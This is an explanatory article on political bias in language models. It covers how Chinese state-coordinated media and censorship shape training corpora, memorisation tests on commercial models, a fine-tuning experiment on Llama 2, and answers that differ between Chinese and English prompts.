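# Political bias in language models trained on web text and state media, and the limits of asking for one correct answer

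## What language models learn from and what counts as political bias

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then continues whatever text a user types. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Political bias in a language model means, loosely, a slant in its answers about politics, governments or history, and the slant can change with the language of the question. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, and it answered that China does not generally count as one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'"

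Neither answer is plainly false, since people disagree about what makes a country democratic. But the answers give English and Chinese readers different impressions of the same government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the test, attributes such differences to government control of the media. To judge whether that explanation is right, and whether the difference counts as bias, readers need to know how developers make a model and what people mean by "bias".

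### From web text to an answer

Developers build a model in stages, and the first and longest is pretraining. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

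Over trillions of tokens, a model lowers its average penalty by learning grammar, many facts, and the phrases people habitually use about a subject. The formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. If most pages about a party congress repeat the wording of the official communiqué, the model learns to predict that wording. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

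Most of the text comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of public web pages. By February 2024 the best-known one, Common Crawl, held text from more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years. The raw text is full of menus, advertisements and duplicates, so developers use programs to detect the language and remove junk and repeated documents. CulturaX, an open collection that Waight and colleagues examined, was filtered in this way and contains 6.3 trillion tokens. Both crawling and filtering can introduce a slant. A crawler copies only what people have published and left open to it, and a filter reflects its developers' idea of good text. A filter that favours polished news prose could keep a state news agency's articles and drop a dissident's forum post, even if its developers never considered politics.

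A base model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions. The developer gives it examples of good answers, then rewards answers that human raters or other models score highly. Both the choice of examples and the raters can introduce a slant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that such influence is often unintentional, but that some people intend to shape the output. Developers also write explicit rules. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. It also describes the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

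Many chatbots now also use retrieval, which means they search for documents when a user asks a question and write the answer from what they find. The answer can then have a slant that isn't in the model's weights, because of how the search results are ranked or which sites the chatbot can access. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) leaves web search out of its evaluation because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources. A good score on that evaluation is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers are unbiased when it writes them from search results.

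Prompt language, the language a user asks the question in, works differently because it affects which part of the training text most influences the answer. When the question is in Chinese, the answer tends to draw more heavily on what the model learned from Chinese text. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which the researchers wrote for Good Authority, explains that where a country forbids its media to criticise the government, the text available in that country's language is likely to contain less criticism.

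The effect of a request's language is hard to isolate. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) built requests from short fixed phrases, translated only those phrases, and let the models reply in any language. This kept the rest of the request the same. But every translation also involves a choice of words, and they acknowledge that without a second, independent translation they cannot fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of their wording.

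### State media, and what states add and remove

State media are news outlets that a state owns, funds or runs. They differ in how much the state controls what they publish. Britain's BBC gets most of its money from a licence fee that Parliament authorises, but its editors decide what to broadcast. China's Xinhua News Agency is part of the state. *A Typology* (Dragomir, 2022) sorts outlets by their funding, their ownership and governance, and their editorial autonomy into seven models, ranging from independence to total control.

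The term "state media" is most misleading for outlets in the middle of the range. State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) has a category for "captured" private media, which are privately owned but depend on government contracts or advertising and adjust their coverage accordingly. In captured public media, the authorities use their hold on an outlet's governance to shape what it publishes. State-controlled media, at the far end of the range, are fully subordinate to the authorities. The study classed 392 of the 606 state and public outlets it surveyed as state-controlled.

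An outlet's ownership is not enough to identify who wrote an article. In China, the central government issues scripted articles that both commercial and party newspapers print. Waight and colleagues therefore use the term "state-coordinated media" for text that a government has scripted or curated, wherever it appears. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they dislike.

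Scripting articles adds text, while censorship removes it or stops people from writing it. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define censorship as the selective exclusion of information, and point out that after decades of it, Chinese online text contains very little about topics such as protests.

Adding text and removing it should affect a model differently. Added text makes certain phrases more probable. Removing text leaves the model with whatever remains, which may be the official account or nothing at all. If there is nothing, the model may invent something. Added text is also easier to study, because researchers can search a training corpus for sentences that match a government script but not for a post that a censor deleted ten years ago. Either act can matter even if the government did not have language models in mind. In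 Good Authority, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence the models' output in the past.

A government can also censor a model directly by requiring developers to restrict the model's answers. The replies may then omit information that was in the training data.

### Four meanings of political bias

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which proposes its own measure, makes the same point. Researchers compare a model's answer with the facts, with public opinion, or with the same model's answer to a comparable case, or they check what the answer leaves out. Much of the confusion in public argument comes from substituting one of these tests for another.

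Political bias is easiest to recognise when a model gets the facts wrong. Pan and Xu asked a model developed in China about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned. The reply described him as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Readers can see this error whatever their view of Chinese politics. But many political questions are contested, meaning that informed people would still disagree even if they had all the facts, so checking facts is of limited use in identifying bias in the answers.

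A model's opinions are often compared with survey answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave models multiple-choice questions from American polls and measured the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of a model's answers and the distributions among Democrats and among Republicans. If 55% of adults favour a policy, 45% oppose it, and a model picks "favour" in 95 runs out of 100, the distance is the difference in shares, 0.40. When there are more than two options, on a scale from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", the distance also depends on how many steps the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

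A survey gives a clear standard of comparison, although somebody must still choose whose opinions count. Törnberg and Schimmel raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that such questionnaires partly measure how the model adjusts to the person it infers is asking, much as people's answers to a pollster depend on who the pollster seems to be.

Unequal treatment can be detected without an outside standard for the correct answer. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls the same military conduct a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when another does. Either term might seem acceptable on its own, and the bias shows only when the two answers are compared.

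Selective silence means omitting facts or views that a fair answer would include. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese-made model's answer left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and emphasised that the government manages the internet according to law. A refusal to answer is the most complete form of silence. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position, though it can look neutral, implicitly favours the stronger side, and that refusing only one side's requests makes the whole system biased.

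An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. The reply about internet censorship could pass a line-by-line fact check, because the Chinese government does regulate the internet through laws, but it fails on what it leaves out. A model that refused to criticise any head of government would treat them all alike but be useless to citizens of every country. One that matched public opinion perfectly would also repeat the public's mistakes. Equal treatment can also lead to false balance, which means presenting a well-supported account and a poorly supported one as equally credible. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which turns editors' standards into rules for grading models, counts false balance as a breach of neutrality.

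The two answers about Chinese democracy fit the same pattern. Each is defensible on the facts, but together they fail a test of equal treatment across languages. The test does not show which answer is better. A developer could improve the score by making the English answer as evasive as the Chinese one, but English-speaking users would then learn less. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), which studies how models spread emphasis across arguments, similarly cautions that the tilt it measures does not establish that a model's lean is wrong.

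### How researchers measure it

Most recent studies begin with paired prompts that differ in a single respect. Anthropic asks for help with the same issue from opposite political sides, for example Democratic and Republican health policy, and compares the depth and evidence of the two replies. Abboud and colleagues write a fictional conflict in which one country attacks another, then swap the countries' names and keep the year, places and alleged crime fixed. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so they also swap invented countries and pairs such as France and Germany as a baseline, and look for differences beyond it.

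The weak point is the assumption that the two cases deserve the same answer. That is true by design in the scenario above, but elsewhere cases that look equivalent can differ in relevant ways. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) considers an employee whom colleagues keep interrupting in meetings, described once as Black and once as white. A model that offers more social background for the Black employee might be following a stereotype, or it might be accurately describing how workplaces treat people. Han's remedy is to ask again with the labels replaced by a description of each person's position at work, and then with explicit evidence for or against the explanation, to see whether the gap persists. This helps to interpret the gap, but someone still has to decide which differences are relevant.

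In one part of their study, Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare pairs of replies, one to a Chinese prompt and one to the English version, and choose the one more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. The assistants saw both replies in the same language, after translation, so they could not tell which prompt each reply came from.

Human raters are slow and expensive, but their main weakness is that they disagree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two people who use two labels equally often and agree on 80% of texts have a kappa of 0.60. The two English-language raters who checked the measure of Amayuelas and colleagues also reached 0.60, which is respectable for this kind of work but still allows for much reasonable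 disagreement about what a slanted text looks like.

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares the answers of other models. A script sends the judge the question, the answers and a rubric, and the judge returns a score or a letter. In the test by Amayuelas and colleagues, the judge returns A if the pair of answers helps one side more, B if it helps the other side more, and C if it treats both sides equally. Two refusals get the same C as two full answers, so this test cannot detect when a model refuses equally on both sides. Anthropic counts refusals separately.

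LLM judges often agree with each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because models that learned from much the same web text may share the same lean. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. *PoliticsBench* (2026) includes a direct check of accuracy, in which three judges scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a deliberately balanced text. Their average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively, with positive numbers for the left. The judges ranked the texts in the right order but scored the balanced one as left-leaning.

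LLM judges also have faults unrelated to politics. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour an answer because of its position in the pair, its length, or because they wrote it themselves. The rubric can also cause problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude, using the same rubric, failed it. Han concludes that in open-ended explanations the judge's instructions partly define what they are supposed to measure. This seems right, and it means that scores from different rubrics are not comparable.

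Researchers can partly check and correct a model judge's errors. Abboud and colleagues judge every pair in both orders, repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer, hide the country names in a subset, and have two people score 50 pairs blind. In their audit of answers to Chinese and English prompts, Waight and colleagues had three human assistants label a random sample of the judge's cases and took the majority vote as correct. They then used the judge's errors on that sample to adjust the estimates for the rest. This can remove errors that only the judge makes, but not a bias that the three assistants share.

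## How state media gets into training data

Text that a government wrote can reach a language model through ordinary steps. Officials script an article, newspapers reprint it, other websites copy or imitate it, and a crawler collects the copies. The developer's filters then keep the copies because they are well written. Researchers have documented this path best for China, where they used leaked instructions to editors to help identify the articles the government had scripted.

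### From a government script to a web crawl

A scripted article usually starts at a state source such as Xinhua, and the Communist Party's Publicity Department tells newspapers to print it. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) identifies scripted articles from 2012 to 2022 by looking for groups of nearly identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 party and commercial newspapers. Newspapers share weather reports and football stories too, but these rarely formed such large groups. The researchers also checked the groups against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

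According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford University brief on the study, the share of articles in party newspapers that were scripted rose from 6.1% in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. On front pages, it rose from 6.7% to 20.3% by 2021. During major political meetings, scripts made up more than half of the articles in party papers and more than 30% in commercial ones. They also made up about a tenth of the headline articles on the home page of Sina.com, a popular commercial news portal. Scripts matter most when there is little other reporting. In the first weeks of 2020, 708 newspapers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about the new coronavirus, nearly all of them scripted. Coverage did not surge until 21 January, two days before the Wuhan lockdown.

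State media articles are mostly free to read. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that has weakened newspapers in democracies, which may explain why they often have no paywall. Independent publishers need the income, and many now try to keep AI crawlers out. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may not visit the site. Crawlers can ignore the file, though those run by large AI companies generally obey it.

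Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on thousands of news sites that a media-rating organisation had graded for reliability. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites now block CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports a similar gap between moderate and hyperpartisan news sites. Neither comparison is specifically about state media, so both are indirect evidence here.

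Publishers went further in 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time had begun to block AI crawlers by default and admit only those on an approved list. American digital publishers told Common Crawl to stop copying their pages and delete the copies it already had, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). In October, AI companies promised to honour a single standard instruction instead of a separate command for each crawler, according to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026). Publishers have good reasons for these measures, but if independent newspapers use the new instruction and state outlets don't, state outlets will make up an even larger share of the crawl.

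Reprinting also improves a text's chances of being crawled. Each month Common Crawl's software fetches a roughly random selection of addresses from a much larger list, so an article on 200 websites is far more likely to be included than an article on one.

The next filters mostly test form. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe filtering text for a model covering 34 European languages. They discarded pages with fewer than 50 words, with too many digits or capital letters, or with too few common words such as "and" or "the". A news agency's article passes all of these tests whether or not it is true. They also removed repeated paragraphs, but only those in which more than half of the five-word sequences had appeared before, so a paragraph that mixes a few official phrases with other words would remain in the data.

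### How much state-coordinated text is in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues measured how much state media remains in training data after crawling and filtering. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, with two collections of state-coordinated media: about 423,000 scripted newspaper articles, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine known as Xi Jinping Thought.

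The researchers compared documents by the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences. If neither document repeats a sequence, this equals k / √(mn), where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and k is the number they share. The researchers counted a pair as a match at 0.2 or above. Two articles with 500 sequences each reach that threshold when they share 100.

They chose 0.2 after two research assistants judged, for a sample of pairs, whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a third. For pairs between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%. So most matches reflect copying, though a few are probably accidental.

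About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. Pages that mention football or the weather matched at close to this average rate. For pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. In the training data, official wording is therefore much more common in text about Chinese politics than in Chinese text generally.

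These percentages count documents that contain official wording, and most of them share only some passages with a script rather than reprinting it. A foreign newspaper that quotes a communiqué to criticise it could also match. However, the two collections contain only part of what the Chinese state publishes. The researchers found higher rates when they instead used articles from Xinhua and transcripts of the main state television news.

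Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The true figure may be higher because the list of websites was incomplete, but the ten sites with the most matches included a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think the text gets in mainly because standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet and also, to a lesser extent, because crawlers collect newspapers that must carry scripts. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, one of the researchers describes phrasing that moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it "looks like part of the broader information environment." Blocking every official Chinese website would therefore leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

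The study's best-known figure is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. This figure compares documents matched by their wording with documents that have a Wikipedia web address. If another site copied a Wikipedia article and the filters kept only that copy, the article would not count as Wikipedia. The researchers also matched the text of Wikipedia articles in the same way as the scripts, and found matches for 0.13% of the corpus. On this fairer comparison, state-coordinated text is still about 12 times as common.

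### What memorised phrases prove

CulturaX is open, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data and could have removed state-coordinated text from it. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether commercial models could recite such text. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media, and another 1,000 typical of the rest of the Chinese web. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

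The comparison divided the edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, by the length of the longer text. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven changes. Three versions of GPT and two of Claude each completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. For example, a model perfectly completed a slogan about strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences" and achieving the "Two Upholds". The models recalled the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary web phrases, which included stock disclaimers such as the notice that reposting an article does not imply agreement with it.

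A model that completes such a slogan has very probably seen it more than once in training, since models memorise repeated text more readily. The researchers also checked whether the state phrases were easier to guess than the ordinary ones, and estimated that they were harder. But a completed slogan does not show which page the model learned it from. To find out whether models had seen whole articles, the researchers repeated the test with 30-word sequences and with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts, and the models reproduced some of these too.

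The percentages are a poor measure of how much state text is in the training data. Models can recite only a small part of the text they were trained on. Researchers estimated about 1% for GPT-J, an older open model. The test also used phrases chosen because they were likely to be memorised, and it excluded refusals, which were somewhat more common for state phrases. A model that can recite a slogan won't necessarily repeat the view behind it when a user asks about Chinese politics. Only an experiment on the training data can show whether it does.

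Developers have since replaced the models used in the original test. *Memorization Evidence*, an online update, repeats the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher rates. Messing, one of the researchers, says they expected this of larger models, and that state phrases still score at least as high as general web text. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. Still, there is no sign that developers have removed these phrases.

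### State media in other languages

Matching text in this way requires a large collection of government scripts, which researchers do not have for most countries. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched by web address instead. They found the websites of the outlets listed by State Media Monitor and extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora filtered from Common Crawl. This produced 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million without repeats from different crawls. They kept the repeats to describe the corpora as developers use them.

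State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 5.3% of the Arabic. Li and colleagues use "controlled" for outlets that State Media Monitor classifies as either state-controlled or captured. Controlled outlets published 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages and 83.3% of the Arabic ones, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages and 4% of all Arabic pages in the dataset.

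State media can supply a large share of a language's pages and still be independent of government control. They supply 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent public broadcasters. The shares are high because these languages have little other text online. Russian and Chinese have far more, so state media supply only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese.

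A search by web address can miss much of the official wording in a corpus. Waight and colleagues searched Chinese text by wording and found about eight times as much as the search by web address did. The two searches covered different corpora, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the figures for Turkmen or Belarusian may also understate how much official wording a model is trained on in those languages.

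In English, state media fell from 0.36% of pages in the 2013 crawl to 0.19% in 2025, while controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. Controlled outlets therefore grew from about 0.14% of the whole crawl (0.36% × 0.39) to about 0.18% (0.19% × 0.93).

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
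| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The jump from 39% to 93% happened mostly because independent public media almost disappeared, falling from about 2,200 pages in every million to about 130. Pages from controlled outlets became only about a quarter more common.

In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In late 2024 independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling. A developer who uses only the newest crawls will therefore get a selection tilted further toward controlled pages than one who also uses older crawls.

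These numbers depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's status can change. The most important change was to the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. State Media Monitor moved it from independent to controlled in 2025, which alone put 58.3% of the 15.7 million American pages in the controlled group. The trend runs in the same direction with the 2022 labels. The controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, and independent outlets fall from about 0.24% of the crawl to 0.03%, a sevenfold drop instead of the sixteenfold drop found with the 2025 labels.

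State-controlled outlets don't share a single viewpoint either. Those publishing in English include Qatar's Al Jazeera and the state outlets of Singapore, South Africa, Russia and China. Together, state media make up a tiny part of the English crawl. Li and colleagues note that state media's share of news pages alone would be a more useful figure, but they did not calculate it. A model has plenty of other text to learn from in English, but very little in Uyghur or Turkmen.

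### What censorship leaves out

Searching for official wording cannot reveal what a censor removed, but researchers can compare text the government censors with text on the same subjects that it does not. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu, with Chinese Wikipedia.

China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015. Baidu Baike remains available there, and by 2019 it was 16 times as large, which makes it attractive as training data. Its staff review every edit before publication, and editors must register under their real names. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders and the military, editors may cite only government media. Baidu Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on the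 protests and on one of their leaders, Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

The study predates today's chatbots and used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words that often occur together have similar lists. Yang and Roberts took embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopedia with the same method. To measure whether a word such as "democracy" lay closer to positive words like "stability" or to negative ones like "chaos", they subtracted its average cosine similarity to the negative words from its average similarity to the positive ones.

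The gaps between the encyclopedias are effect sizes, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. Compared with Wikipedia, Baidu Baike placed words about democracy closer to chaos (−0.50) and words about the Communist Party closer to stability (1.05). The gap for freedom (−0.62) disappeared with a general list of positive and negative words, but the gaps for democracy and the party remained.

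With the general list, the names of dissidents had more positive associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the embeddings to form clear associations. Of the 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them in Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia was much smaller. Measuring censorship by tone can therefore mislead, because text that barely mentions a dissident can look less hostile than text that discusses them at length.

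Yang and Roberts also trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same training headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. The most accurate kind of program was right 82.8% of the time with the Baidu Baike embeddings and 81.6% with the Wikipedia ones, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer Wikipedia. But the two versions made different mistakes. When a headline said that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, a simpler program labelled it negative with the Baidu Baike embeddings and positive, as people did, with the Wikipedia ones. The differences were generally smaller in the most accurate program, and for headlines about elections they were too small to distinguish from chance.

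The comparison cannot isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge, because the two encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them. Censorship has affected Wikipedia too, so neither encyclopedia shows what people would have written without government interference. When China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, contributors outside the mainland also wrote less, apparently because they had lost readers.

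### Filtering as a remedy

Bergmanis and colleagues, who work at the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, tried to keep falsehoods from Russian state-controlled media out of their model's Russian text. They began by removing websites that authorities in the European Union had banned, using lists such as that of Latvia's media regulator. They still found strongly anti-Western text and propaganda against Ukraine in what remained.

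The researchers sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. They then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method needs few resources and probably removed much propaganda. But it sorts by subject, so it removes an exiled Russian journalist's report on a battle along with Kremlin talking points about it. This leaves the kind of gap a censor would leave, though for a different reason, and the model can still learn about the war from its Ukrainian, Polish or English text. The benchmarks for the base model covered grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so they do not show whether the filter improved the model's political answers.

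More precise filters also have drawbacks. Filtering by web address would catch few of the Chinese matches, since most come from ordinary websites. Filtering by wording would also delete pages by critics who quote the government at length. In Uyghur, dropping all state media would remove more than a sixth of the available text.

Someone must also decide what counts as propaganda. Tilde relied partly on lists drawn up by public authorities, and other governments keep their own. Even a careful independent list can change quickly. A developer who excluded every outlet that State Media Monitor classifies as controlled would have kept Voice of America in 2024 and dropped it in 2025. Yang and Roberts suggest that an unbiased corpus would exclude no idea in advance. A filter that removes whole subjects cannot meet that standard. Removing known scripts and publishing the list comes closer, because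 outsiders can then check and dispute what the developer removed.

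## How state-written text changes a model's answers

To test whether state-coordinated text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained a small open model further on Chinese text, then looked for the same effect in commercial models. The clearest test would be to train two large models from scratch, one with state-coordinated text and one without, but that is too expensive for most researchers.

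### Adding Chinese news to an open model

The researchers chose Llama 2 13b, a base model with 13 billion weights that Meta lets people download. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. The researchers made three copies and continued pretraining each on different Chinese text. The first copy got scripted news, the articles that the central government had issued to newspapers. The second got unscripted articles from state-controlled Chinese newspapers. The third got a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding pages that shared much wording with official text.

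For each scripted article, the researchers found an unscripted one from the same year, of similar length and on the same broad topic, such as local politics or business. Any difference between the two copies of the model should therefore come mainly from the scripting. The match is imperfect, because two articles about local politics can cover very different events.

To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A layer with a table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. Each copy trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version every 6,400 examples. They then gave the original model and every saved version the same post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English, so that each could answer questions.

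The test had 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the new version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. The new version's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer was chosen, so 50% means no difference. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the result.

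The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The researchers give these examples, translated from Chinese and summarised here:

| Text added | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Random web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, and the electoral system is multi-party |
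| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but there are problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy become steadily more favourable down the table, but those about elections do not. The version trained on random web pages was less critical of the elections than the one trained on unscripted news, and its description of a multi-party system could make readers think parties compete for power. These answers are examples, and the evidence for the result is the win rate over all 144 questions.

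Random Chinese web pages also had an effect, even though the researchers had removed those closest to official wording. Censorship may explain this, since it affects what people in China write even when they copy nothing from the government. Chinese speakers may also write more warmly about China than English speakers do. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but it does show that scripted news had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

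A win rate does not show how large a change is, because a model whose answers all became very slightly more favourable could win every comparison. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers. The main result also held with a smaller LoRA correction and with a later model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment differs from commercial training mainly in its timing. Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the Chinese text came after the rest of the pretraining. An anonymous referee for *Nature*, which published the study, objected that commercial developers mix official text with a much larger amount of neutral and critical writing. The researchers replied that official wording makes up a large share of the Chinese text about political leaders and institutions, but they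 agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. The timing was the same for all three copies, so it cannot explain why scripted news had the largest effect. But the experiment cannot show how strong that effect would be in a commercial model.

### Why the effect is strongest in Chinese

The researchers asked the scripted-news version the same questions about China in eight languages. The shift was largest in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland newspapers. The shift was also large in Japanese and in traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, but smaller in Korean. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than the Chinese ones.

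Shared tokens offer an explanation. Training on a sentence adjusts the weights that help the model predict its tokens, so it should most affect questions that contain the same tokens. The word for "politics", for example, has the same two characters in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and Japanese, while Korean usually writes the word in the Korean alphabet. English shares almost no tokens with Chinese.

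Earlier research that Waight and colleagues cite supports this account. It found that some weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages, and that models answer factual questions more consistently across two languages when those languages share more vocabulary. The experiment measured only the answers, not which weights had changed, so the explanation remains an inference.

The *Nature* referee thought it unsurprising that a model trained on censored Chinese text would answer differently in Chinese. The researchers replied that languages share many of a model's weights, and that post-training in one language can change behaviour in others. For example, training a model to produce less toxic text in one language can make it less toxic in others. Post-training in English could therefore have removed the slant in Chinese as well, but in the experiment it did not.

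The added news changed the model's answers less when the researchers translated the post-training instructions and answers from English into Chinese, even though the content stayed the same. Commercial developers do much more post-training, in many languages, and other evidence suggests that post-training can matter more than the pretraining text. The experiment with Llama is therefore a poor guide to how much such news would change a finished chatbot's answers.

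### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Outsiders can test this without seeing the training data, by asking the same question in both languages and using the English answer as the baseline.

Waight and colleagues first had nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese and familiar with Chinese politics, compare GPT-3.5's answers blind. The questions included whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a "rubber stamp". The researchers published their plan before collecting the ratings, which prevented them from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards.

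One answer in each pair was a translation, and raters might prefer text that reads like an original. The researchers randomly showed some pairs in Chinese and others in English to roughly cancel out any such preference. Raters chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for the 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries.

That second average covers questions about other countries, and the results varied by question. On some, most raters preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt, and on others, most preferred the answer to the English one. So the language of the question can affect answers about other countries too, but not in a consistent direction.

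The researchers then used LLM judges to compare answers from four models to 828 questions about six countries: China, North Korea, Russia, Germany, Britain and the United States. GPT-4o judged the two GPT models, and Claude Opus judged the two Claude models. For questions about China, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt this often:

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China |
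|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

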